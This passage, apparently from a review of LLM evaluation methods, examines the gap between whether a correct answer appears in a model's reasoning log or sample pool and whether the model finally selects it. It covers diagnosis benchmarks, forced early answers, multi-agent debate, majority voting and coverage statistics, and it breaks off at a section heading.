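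Some of the most publicised results in medical AI come from lists of diagnoses with no maximum length. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The right diagnosis was on its list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. A critic writing as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that this kind of scoring rewards a model for naming many diseases. The critic notes that on a set of 101 cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right in 66.3% and its first ten included the right one in 81.2%, and attributes the difference to enumeration.

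A disease in eighth place may be there only because the list had room for it, which is a fair objection to calling every such case an adjudication failure. But a long list doesn't guarantee that the right disease will be on it. LLaMA 2 also had ten guesses in the cases that Hirosawa and colleagues used, and it named the right disease in only 54.6% of them.

The benefit of extra guesses seems to level off. Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, asked several models for at least ten ranked diagnoses in each of 50 complex cases. Counting the top five diagnoses instead of only the first raised accuracy significantly, but counting ten instead of five did not raise it significantly further. Fifty cases are too few to rule out a small improvement, and in the much larger set from Reese and colleagues, going from three diagnoses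 to ten added 5.6 points. Comparisons of gaps should therefore use the same number of candidates or report recall at several list lengths.

### How well would guessing do?

A conversion rate also needs a baseline. If a pool contains n different candidates and exactly one is right, a system that picks at random will have a conversion rate of 1/n. That is 50% with two candidates, 33% with three and 10% with ten.

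In the hierarchical arrangement, if the Senior Resident had struck out one of the three diagnoses at random and the Attending Physician had picked randomly between the other two, the right diagnosis would have survived with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The actual conversion rate was about 93%. The adversarial arrangement's 62% is closer to chance if a typical debate put two diseases before the Judge, because a random choice would then have converted 50%. This comparison is rough because we don't know how many diseases a typical debate contained.

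With large pools, even a modest conversion rate can reflect a lot of skill. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected diagnoses from a panel of language models, averaging 26.7 different candidates per case from the first visit. When the right disease was among them, picking at random would find it roughly 4% of the time. The paper's system, which learned how to weigh the models' suggestions, put the right disease first in 65.5% of all cases.

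The 1/n rule assumes that the candidates are all different and that each is equally likely to be picked. Neither is true of a majority vote. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a model made eight attempts at a multiple-choice question whose answer was J. Three attempts gave no readable answer, three gave A, one gave J and one gave F. A random choice among the three distinct answers would be right a third of the time, and a random choice among the five readable attempts a fifth of the time. The majority vote was A, and with these attempts it could not have been J.

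Repetition helps when the repeated answer is right. Gemma's first program was correct for 878 of the 938 problems that at least one of its five programs solved. Always submitting the first program would therefore have given a conversion rate of 94%, not 20%. The ranking method's rate was 98.5%, a smaller improvement than that figure alone might suggest.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with this by comparing a selector with both a single attempt and a perfect choice. Its measure, oracle-gap recovery, is the share of the gap between those two that the selector closes. On the coding problems, perfect selection would have solved 60 more problems than Gemma's first attempts did, and the ranking method solved 46 more (77%). For Qwen3-32B, perfect selection would have solved 16 more, and the ranking method solved only five more (31%). Despite this difference,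 the two models had almost the same conversion rate, 98.5% for Gemma and 98.7% for Qwen.

### How much of a gap could be chance?

With 302 cases, Almasoud's gaps of 1.5, 4.0 and 16.7 points correspond to net differences of about 5, 12 and 50 cases. A net difference of 12 could be 12 − 0 or 32 − 20, and the uncertainty is different for each.

It would be wrong to treat recall and accuracy as if they came from two separate groups of patients. For the hierarchical arrangement, that would give a 95% interval of about 8 points either side of the 4.0-point gap. But both scores come from the same cases, and in most cases they agree: either the right answer was in the log and the system chose it, or it was missing and the system got the case wrong. Only the b and c cases affect the gap. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the formula for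 paired results like these, which its authors used to compare a model's answers before and after extra training:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. For the hierarchical arrangement, suppose b = 12 and c = 0. The expression under the root is 12 − 144/302, or 11.52. Its square root is 3.39, and dividing by 302 gives a standard error of 0.0112, or 1.1 points. The interval then runs from about 1.8 to 6.2 points.

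Now suppose that b = 32 and c = 20. The gap is the same, but the standard error is 2.4 points and the interval runs from about −0.7 to 8.6. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because Almasoud doesn't report b and c separately.

Chance is a poor explanation for the adversarial gap, even in the most extreme case, where every correct final answer came from outside the log. In that case, b would be about 133 and c about 82, and the interval would run from roughly 7 to 26 points. The different scoring rules could still account for some of the gap.

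The collaborative gap is much less secure. The formula is unreliable when b and c are small, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, switches to an exact calculation when they add up to fewer than 25. Suppose b = 5 and c = 0. If such cases were equally likely to go either way, all five would fall on the same side one time in 16, so this could easily be luck. But if the design makes c impossible, a single b case proves that adjudication failures happen, and only their frequency is uncertain. Five in 302 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.7% to 3.8%.

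These calculations treat every answer as either right or wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a more general method that also works with half credit. It subtracts the accuracy score from the recall score for each case, which gives a number between −1 and 1. The average of these numbers is the gap, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. The same method can compare two arrangements by using the difference between their numbers in each case.

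Without those case-by-case numbers, we can only estimate whether the hierarchical gap is really bigger than the collaborative one. Even if c were zero in both and their failures were unrelated, the 2.5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

Wang also distinguishes between the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of questions and the uncertainty from a model answering differently on another run. Wang found that the second is usually larger when two models are compared on the same questions. Averaging several runs of each arrangement might therefore make the comparison considerably more precise, but it wouldn't remove the uncertainty from having only 302 patients.

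## Logs in which a correct answer was reached and then dropped

Researchers find cases in which a system reached a correct answer and then dropped it by recording its answers over time. Some record what a single model would answer at several points in its reasoning, and others record what each model in a group answers before and after a discussion. In mathematics, single models seem to drop correct answers only rarely. Groups can drop many more, depending on the models and their instructions.

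### Making a model answer early

A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it gives an answer, so researchers make it answer early. They copy the reasoning trace up to a checkpoint, add text that ends the reasoning and prompts for a final answer, and let the model complete the copy. This doesn't affect the original trace. They repeat the process at regular intervals to get a sequence of answers, which may be right at one checkpoint and wrong at the next.

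In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) used this method on small models solving mathematics problems. They forced an answer every 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and usually cut the model off at 4,096. They counted the right answer as lost if the model gave it at one of these points in the first 2,048 tokens but finished with a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lost the right answer in 100 of 2,936 traces, or 3.4%. The rate was 3.8% on a harder set of olympiad problems and 1.9% for a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B.

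The losses make up a larger share of the wrong answers than of all answers. On the olympiad problems, 51.2% of the final answers were wrong, so about 7% of the wrong answers (3.8/51.2) came after a right one. On the easier problems the share was probably nearer 15%, if accuracy across all the traces was close to the 77.3% that Zhou and colleagues report for a subset. The remaining errors aren't all retrieval failures. A model could also have found and then lost the right answer in the second half of its reasoning, or between two checkpoints.

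Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much early stopping could help if someone who knew the right answer picked the best checkpoint in each trace. The accuracy of this perfect stopping rule is the recall of the forced answers, and its improvement over final accuracy is the reasoning gap. For the 1.5B model, recall was 79.1% and final accuracy 77.3%, a gap of 1.8 points. For a 7B model, they were 80.0% and 77.5%, a gap of 2.5 points. Since the final answer is one of the available choices, c is zero and nothing offsets the lost answers. But the tests covered only 110 and 80 traces, so each gap comes from two lost answers.

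### How far to trust a forced answer

The number of lost answers researchers find depends on how often they force the model to answer. In a set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found five losses when they forced an answer every 1,024 or 512 tokens, and seven when they forced one every 256. Extra checkpoints can only add to the count, so comparisons between models should use the same spacing.

The text added to force an answer may also change that answer. Some of the interrupted traces led to an answer even without this text, so Zhou and colleagues could compare the two. Both answers were right or both were wrong in 85.7% of these cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the added text matters little, but a disagreement in one case out of seven is large compared with a loss rate of 3.4%.

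In another experiment, the researchers chose 90 points where the model had the right answer and inserted a sentence that falsely reported an error and gave a wrong answer as the correction. When they made the model answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time and usually repeated the inserted answer. When they let it continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. A forced answer can therefore repeat the latest text in the trace even when the model would correct that text if it kept reasoning.

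In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), researchers inserted a complete correct solution into the trace, as though the model had written it. They expected the model to adopt the solution, but in one extreme case it almost always gave a wrong answer. This is an unusually clear adjudication failure, because the right answer was certainly in the log.

### A few problems cause most of the losses

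A single lost answer could be a random slip. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which the 1.5B model had the right answer and ran four new continuations from each. All four kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and 3.6% of all the continuations lost it. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended in a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations kept the right one, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

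The losses in the 2,936 traces are also concentrated in a few problems. The traces came from eight attempts at each of 367 problems, and the ten worst problems produced 40% of the losses. Something about those problems repeatedly leads the model away from the right answer. A gap measured on a small test could therefore change a lot if a few questions were different.

### Do models talk themselves out of right answers by thinking too long?

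*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common finding that accuracy first rises with the length of a trace and then falls. One explanation is that models find the right answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports some evidence that seems to fit this explanation. On easier puzzles, reasoning models often found the correct solution early and went on to explore incorrect ones, while on somewhat harder puzzles they explored wrong solutions first and found the right one late.

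However, a model can explore a wrong solution without choosing it, and the falling accuracy is more simply explained by which problems the model finishes first. Suppose that a model is working on four problems and its current answers to three of them are right. If it finishes two of those three, accuracy on the unfinished problems drops from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed.

Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes of answer. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5B model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. The traces that finished in that interval were more often right than the rest, so their departure lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while changes of answer in the traces that continued raised it by 8.5 points. Accuracy in continuing traces improved in all eleven combinations of model, test and settings that they tried, though in one the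 improvement could easily have been chance.

That average is a net figure, like the reasoning gap, so further reasoning can help overall and still lose some right answers. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The problems all came from mathematics, where a model can often check its work. A diagnosis is harder to check, so models might lose right answers more often when making one.

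### Promising moments in failed traces

In *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of approach. Because a single forced answer may be right by luck, they sampled ten answers at each stopping point and used the share that were right to estimate the model's chance of success.

Many traces that ended in a wrong answer contained a point where the model was likely to succeed. An and colleagues cut such traces short at a point where all ten sampled answers were right, then removed unhelpful steps. This turned 15.6% of the wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B into right ones, and 7.8% of those from another small model. The first figure is close to the rough estimate of 15% given above for the same model, although they used only problems that the model had failed in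 all four attempts.

Finding these points required knowing the right answer, so no one could use the method directly on a new question. Choosing the best moment in each trace also leaves some room for luck. A model with an even chance of success would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand tries, but a long trace has many places to try.

A judge model can look for dropped answers without forcing the model under test to answer early. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), GPT-5 reads each failed trace and must label the error "overthinking" if the model reached the correct answer at any point but didn't commit to it. This label doesn't identify why the model abandoned the answer, which could have been a slip in arithmetic. In *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026), the judge model compares the full trace with the longest portion that still led to a correct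 forced answer, then classifies the error in the added reasoning as a misread image, a calculation error or a logical error. These categories are more useful than the "overthinking" label for choosing a remedy.

### Settling on the wrong answer early

In other errors, the model seems to settle on a wrong answer early rather than reach the correct one and later drop it. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, studied multiple-choice questions about images that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly. They measured how strongly the model favoured each option at the start of its reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option was ahead by the halfway point and stayed ahead.

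Some of those wrong options may have led from the start, so this isn't a count of right answers dropped. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268, and slightly behind after the first quarter. We can't tell from such a small shift in the average how many individual questions had a change of lead. The test also supplied the correct option, so the model didn't have to come up with it.

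*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that early steps matter. When the first step of a trace pointed to a wrong answer, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. Part of this gap must arise because hard problems produce both wrong first steps and wrong final answers, but accuracy was also lower among problems of similar difficulty. If a model commits to a wrong answer this early, the right one may never appear in the log, and the result is a retrieval failure even if poor judgement in the first few lines caused it.

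### Changes of answer in a group

Groups of models produce a more natural record, because every member states an answer in each round. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model first answered alone, then in each of two rounds read the others' reasoning and gave an updated answer. The prompt described the other responses as "additional advice" and didn't tell the models to attack them. The majority answer counted as the group's answer.

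More answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to give up a right answer when neither of the other two models shared it. To test whether the models were agreeing out of politeness, Wynn and colleagues then told them that they would receive a payoff for correct answers. This didn't significantly reduce the number of right answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number rose.

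The effect on the group's accuracy was uneven. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups on three sets of questions, and accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest drop was from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals answering questions from a range of academic subjects. But a group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same subjects, and six of the ten groups improved on school mathematics.

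In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) did ask for criticism and found a more consistent loss. Small models judged whether a student's solution was correct, then reflected on the other verdicts, criticised them and refined their own. All seven groups did worse than their strongest member working alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that the critique step leads a model with a correct verdict to switch to a confident wrong one. Weaker members could also have outvoted a strong one without changing its verdict, particularly in the two groups that mixed different models.

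### What happens to disagreement

The right answer can disappear from later rounds of the log when a group of models reaches agreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, and tested the programs to check the verdicts. The models voted independently, then saw the others' verdicts and some of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous votes rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy rose by less than one point.

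Almost all the changes (96.3%) were towards the majority that the model saw. In one case, a model that had correctly spotted a bug switched to the majority's answer, writing that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

In these results, the size of the reasoning gap depends on which part of the log someone searches. After three rounds, the group was unanimously wrong about 22 of 291 programs. Searching only the final votes would turn up no right verdicts on those programs, so the gap would be zero. But only eight programs had received a unanimously wrong verdict at the start, so at least 14 of the final errors involved a model that had first been right. Searching every round would therefore give a gap of at least 4.8 points. Some of those models may have been right by luck, since the only possible verdicts were "correct" and "incorrect".

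The 291 programs were also easier than average. Shu had to exclude any program for which a model's reply was unreadable, and unreadable replies were much more common when the vote was close.

Discussion may not be the main reason for the agreement. When Shu had each model reconsider without seeing the others' verdicts, this produced 79.6% of the increase in unanimity. Showing the models the others' real verdicts without any reasoning produced 91.5%. When Shu showed them random verdicts instead, 89.5% of their changes followed the random majority. So the other models' verdicts affected the direction of the changes, but many changes would probably have happened anyway. A study that counts answers lost in a debate needs a comparison in which the models reconsider alone.

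Disagreement persisted more in *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), where three models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions. Some of the models had instructions that encouraged independence, such as to act as a cautious auditor who resists conformity. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the outvoted model was right on 175 of them. The majority's accuracy was 74.3%. Choosing the right answer whenever any model gave it would have raised accuracy to 84.3%.

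### Does the diagnosis result depend on forced criticism?

The experiments above support part of Almasoud's explanation for the 21-point drop in accuracy when a Critic had to object. Models do abandon right answers after reading other models' arguments, even when no one has told them to argue. But the closest comparison suggests that this wouldn't normally cause such a large drop. Almasoud used copies of one capable model, and when Wynn and colleagues grouped three copies of GPT-4o-mini, accuracy changed by less than one point on each set of questions. All the drops of eight points or more in their experiments came from groups containing only the two weaker models.

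Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested the effect of the instructions more directly. Pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's work, and one of the models also acted as the judge. In the competitive version, the two had to defend opposing positions. In the second version they tried to reach agreement, and in the third they worked together by adding missing evidence and accepting each other's good points. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of real mistakes the system caught with the share of its alarms that were genuine, with more weight on the first:

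| Models (the first also judges) | Stronger model alone | Compete | Agree | Collaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Scores were 12 to 37 points lower when the models competed than when they collaborated. Collaboration also beat the stronger model alone in three of the four pairings, though never by more than three points.

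Besides having different instructions, the collaborative version skipped the discussion when the two models already agreed, and it checked quotations against the source. When Chen, Niu and colleagues let the competitive version skip the discussion too, its score improved but stayed below the collaborative version's for every pair of models. The competitive debaters also invented more evidence and made more overconfident claims.

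Chen, Niu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that competition shouldn't hurt an ideal judge. If the debaters' messages contain no information about the truth, the judge can ignore them and decide as if there had been no debate. A competitive debate can therefore lower accuracy only if the judge is persuaded by bad arguments. This assumes that the judge has some other basis for deciding, which the Judge in Almasoud's debate may not have had.

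Judge models can also lower accuracy without being told to criticise. He and colleagues asked a judge model to read their debate logs and decide when to overrule the majority. Shu reports that only 42.7% of its changes were in the right direction, and overall accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

The most likely explanation of Almasoud's result is therefore that objections were compulsory and the judge was poor. Debate can be run without either problem. Chen, Niu and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which even competitive debate gave judges useful information.

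Debate can also accompany large improvements. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave groups of models puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The groups discussed the characters one at a time. They completely solved 17.3% of the four-character puzzles before the debate and 69.3% after it. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Some of this improvement may come from working through the puzzle step by step, which a single model could also do.

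Wu and colleagues found that the models' main weakness was failing to escape mistakes they shared with the majority. When a model and the majority both started out wrong, the model corrected itself in at most 34.4% of cases, and the weakest model did so in 3.6%. Models that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Models that were right but outnumbered also tended to keep their answers, and did so more often than outnumbered models that were wrong corrected theirs. Majority pressure therefore doesn't always make models drop right answers, and its effect may be weaker where a model can check each claim by logic.

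### Answers that never reach the log

All these methods can miss an answer that the model considered without writing it down. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) summarises several studies in which models appeared to settle on an answer before their visible reasoning ended. In one, cutting the reasoning short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. In another, researchers could use a model's internal activity partway through its reasoning to predict whether its final answer would be right.

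*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted a model's reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer, yet the model sometimes still gave the right one. To rule out the possibility that the model had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again, the researchers removed the question, leaving only the corrupted reasoning. Models still gave some right answers, particularly larger ones.

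Omissions like this lower recall. If the final answer is right but the earlier log doesn't contain it, the case falls under c in the notation used above. If the model considered the right answer without logging it and then rejected it, the log makes an adjudication failure look like a retrieval failure. Both omissions make the reasoning gap too small. The second is much harder to detect, because neither the log nor the final answer contains the right answer.

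Pan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the second kind happens. They replaced the image in each question with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and measured how far the scores fell. At the end of the reasoning, when the model favoured the wrong option, the original image still supported the correct option more strongly than the wrong one. They also increased the model's attention to relevant parts of the image as it answered, without changing the written reasoning. This corrected between 7.2% and 17.8% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and made between 1.4% and 3.4% of its right answers wrong.

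Forced answers can recover some of what a trace omits, because a model may give the right answer at a checkpoint before writing it in the trace. They can also overstate recall, since a model that has to answer immediately may guess the right answer without ever having seriously considered it. Logs of group discussions contain only the messages that the models sent to one another, so they may leave out possibilities that a model considered in its own reasoning and dropped before it replied.

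## Repeated sampling: how often the right answer is available and how often it is chosen

Almasoud's single agent lacked a recall score, but repeated sampling can supply a substitute called coverage, the share of questions that at least one of k separate tries gets right. A selection rule then picks one answer to each question, and the reasoning gap is coverage minus the accuracy of these picks. The gap is therefore measured on independent samples instead of a log.

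This version is cleaner in that the gap equals the rate of adjudication failure. The final answer always comes from the samples, and the same test of correctness applies to all of them, so c, in the notation used earlier, is zero.

But in repeated sampling, the model generates each answer without access to the others. If one of 16 samples is right and a majority vote discards it, the error comes from the voting rule, because the model never compared that answer with the alternatives. A different rule might have selected the right answer.

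### Estimating coverage

The obvious way to measure coverage at k samples is to draw k samples per question and count the questions with at least one right answer. The result then depends on which samples happened to come up. Researchers usually draw more samples than they need and average over every possible group of k. If r of the n samples for a question are right, then for that question:

coverage at k = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

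C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that a random group of k samples contains no right answer. Suppose 2 of 16 samples are right and k is 4. There are 1,820 groups of four, and 1,001 of them contain no right answer, so the estimate is 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45%. Coverage is the average of these estimates over all the questions.

Estimates are too low on average if we take the shortcut of treating 2/16 as the model's success rate and calculating 1 − (14/16)⁴, which gives 41%.

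*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) plots coverage for up to 10,000 samples per problem, using this estimator, which comes from earlier work on code-writing models. Coverage often kept rising over the whole range. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The methods tested for picking an answer stopped improving at around 100 samples.

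### Three selection rules

Majority voting groups matching answers and picks the largest group, even if it contains fewer than half of the samples. The other two common rules need a verifier, which is a model trained to score answers. Best-of-k picks the single answer with the highest score. Verifier-weighted voting adds up the scores within each group and picks the group with the highest total.

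These rules can pick three different answers from the same samples. Imagine eight attempts at a problem:

| Answer | Number of samples | Score of each | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 12, verifier-weighted voting picks 15 and best-of-k picks 20. Only best-of-k is correct if the right answer is 20, but it misses the right answer if that is 12, which majority voting would have picked.

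### A geometry test with frozen pools

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, compared these rules on 441 hard geometry problems, including 406 that a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on geometry, generated 16 derivations per problem, each with a numerical answer, from a written description of the figure.

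Yue and Qu froze each candidate pool, which means that they saved the 16 samples and ran every selection rule on the same ones. If each rule had worked on fresh samples, a higher score might only have reflected a luckier draw. These are the results, averaged over several training runs of the model and the verifier:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single sample | 24.2% |
| Majority voting | 33.6% |
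| Best-of-16 | 36.5% |
| Verifier-weighted voting | 38.0% |
| Coverage at 16 samples | 68.9% |

With the best of the three rules, the final answer was wrong on 62.0% of the problems. The right answer was missing from the pool for 31.1% of all problems and present but not chosen for 30.9%, which is the gap. But coverage counts a right number however the model reached it, and a judge model found faults in most of the derivations it checked behind right answers.

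Yue and Qu then grouped the problems by how many of the 16 samples were right:

| Right samples | Best-of-16 accuracy | Verifier-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one sample was right, the verifier picked it more often than the 6.25% expected from random choice, but it usually gave some wrong answer a higher score. Weighted voting made this worse, because several mediocre scores for the same wrong answer can add up to more than one good score. Adding scores helped when three or more samples were right.

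The published rates imply that roughly 21% of the problems had one or two right samples and 48% had three or more. On that estimate, the problems with one or two right samples account for about 19 of the 31 points in the gap. Most of the right answers that were available but not chosen were therefore ones the model rarely gave.

Problems with few right samples are also harder, so the number of right samples may not be what causes the poor selection. Yue and Qu partly addressed this with 75 problems that had one or two right samples in some runs and at least three in others. Weighted voting was 24.7 points more accurate on the same problem in runs with at least three right samples. The runs may also have differed in how good the reasoning was, so this doesn't prove that the number of right samples caused the difference.

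A better model doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Replacing the 7B model with a 14B one raised coverage by 2.8 points but selected accuracy by only 0.6, which could easily be chance. Improving the verifier looks more promising. On 184 problems that the specialised solver could handle, a much larger verifier raised accuracy from 53.4% to 57.6%, still below the 79.4% coverage on those problems.

### Rescues and regressions

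In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), three open reasoning models each answered 150 questions from mathematics contests. The majority vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and the right answer appeared among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time, a gap of 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer 43% of the time (95% interval: 32% to 56%). In the other 57% of wrong votes, no method of choosing among the samples could have helped.

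Ma and Zhang tested several ways of replacing the vote with another answer. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy, so:

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / number of cases

This has the same weakness as the reasoning gap, since large numbers of rescues and regressions can cancel out. Reporting both avoids the problem.

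Each method produced eight more attempts, and Ma and Zhang replaced the original vote only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the extra attempts came from more reasoning by the same model, five or more agreed on a different answer in only 1% of cases. When the original vote was wrong, the extra attempts usually didn't agree on any answer.

Asking the model to write programs that calculate the answer worked better. Requiring five programs to agree rescued 2.81 wrong answers and spoiled 0.67 right ones per 100 cases. Requiring six rescued 2.59 and spoiled none. The net gains were similar, at 2.15 and 2.59 points.

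A second model could produce many more rescues. With help from Qwen3-30B, the weakest model gained 14.0 points when five attempts had to agree. But Qwen3-30B did at least as well alone, so the improvement probably came from using a more capable model rather than from better judgement about the weaker model's answers. The programs and the second model could also produce answers that were not among the original 16, so a rescue doesn't show that the original error was an adjudication failure.

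The same accounting works when a judge model has to choose from a fixed pool. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* compares two ways of choosing a program from a pool, using 2,888 pools that each held five solutions to a coding problem. The first program was right in 72.3% of the pools, and coverage was 84.1%. Choosing by running the tests that came with each problem produced 235 rescues and no regressions relative to the first program. A judge model from the same family as the one that wrote the programs produced 199 rescues, but its 98 regressions cancelled about half of them.

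Its gap was 8.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the tests, with the same programs to choose from. The comparison favours the tests because they reveal part of what the official grading checks, but it still shows how much the gap depends on the selector.

### How much does selection add?

A high conversion rate may only mean that the pool contains many right answers. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by including a random pick for comparison. In its system, up to four copies of a model, some with different instructions to encourage variety, write and run programs to answer questions about tables of data. A judge model then compares the outputs and either chooses one or rejects them all and triggers another round.

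They scored several selection rules on the same 263 pools, in which coverage was 77.6%:

| Selection rule | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 62.9% | 14.7 |
| Majority voting | 63.1% | 14.5 |
| Judge model | 66.9% | 10.7 |

The judge model's conversion rate was 86%, but picking at random would have given 81%, because on average 2.32 of the 3.66 usable outputs in a pool were right. The judge beat majority voting by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.3.

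Most of the outputs were right, but in 63.9% of the pools no two matched, so majority voting was no better than chance. The outputs probably failed to match because they had to have the same layout to count as a match. Two programs could find the same number and not match if they laid out their tables differently. Like Almasoud's keyword search, voting needs a reliable way to recognise equivalent answers.

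The judge model failed to choose a right answer in 28 of the pools that contained one. It chose a wrong output in 17 of these and rejected the whole pool in the other 11. A later round could still find a right answer after a rejection, so the gap for a single round overstates how many right answers are lost in the end. In 53 of the 59 pools where every output was wrong, the judge accepted one anyway.

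Selection added almost nothing in *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), where models read an instruction and predicted where to click on a screenshot. Four models each made one standard prediction and then eight more with some randomness. Coverage over the eight was 5.1 to 11.0 points higher than the accuracy of the single prediction. Selecting the sampled point with the smallest total distance to the others changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points compared with the single prediction.

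The explanation is similar to the one for the geometry result. When the standard prediction was wrong but one of the eight was right, the right location often appeared only once or twice, so a rule that favours the point nearest to all the others will usually discard it.

### A gap needs its k

With one sample there is nothing to choose between, so coverage equals accuracy and the gap is zero. A second sample can raise coverage but doesn't help voting. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), which averages voting accuracy over every group of k samples to match the coverage estimator, notes that voting on two valid answers with random tie-breaking has no systematic advantage over using one. If a model is right half the time, two samples therefore give a coverage of 75%, a voting accuracy of 50% and a gap of 25 points.

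More samples widened the gap in the geometry test, just as longer lists of diagnoses did in the earlier examples:

| Samples | Coverage | Verifier-weighted accuracy | Gap (points) | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 22.5 | 63% |
| 16 | 68.9% | 38.0% | 30.9 | 55% |

Both rows use the same model, verifier and problems. With eight more attempts per problem, the system chose about as many right answers as before.

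Whether an error counts as a retrieval failure or an adjudication failure depends on k, the number of samples. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible text some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited samples. Every remaining error would then count as an adjudication failure, even on subjects the model knew nothing about. At a small k, many answers the model could produce will look like retrieval failures, and some facts it has stored may not appear in any sample.

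The gap can depend on sampling settings other than the number of samples. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* reports results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For one model, all five answers were the same in 87.5% of the pools, and perfect selection would have added 3.0 points to the accuracy of the first sample. For a weaker model, all five were the same in 94.4% of the pools, and the possible gain was 0.7 points. The weaker model's gap was smaller because it repeated itself more often. Sampling with more randomness might have increased both gaps, so a report should include the sampling settings along with k.

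Requiring more than one success reduces the influence of lucky samples. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) counts a problem as covered only if a model's success rate reaches a chosen threshold. With 16 samples, a 5% threshold requires one right answer and a 10% threshold requires two.

If we required three right answers in the geometry test, coverage would fall from 68.9% to roughly 48% and would exceed the selected accuracy by about 10 points instead of 31. That difference would no longer be the exact rate of adjudication failure, because the selector sometimes found a right answer that appeared only once or twice. But it would be more informative about answers that the model could produce fairly regularly.

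### How training can narrow the gap without adding reach

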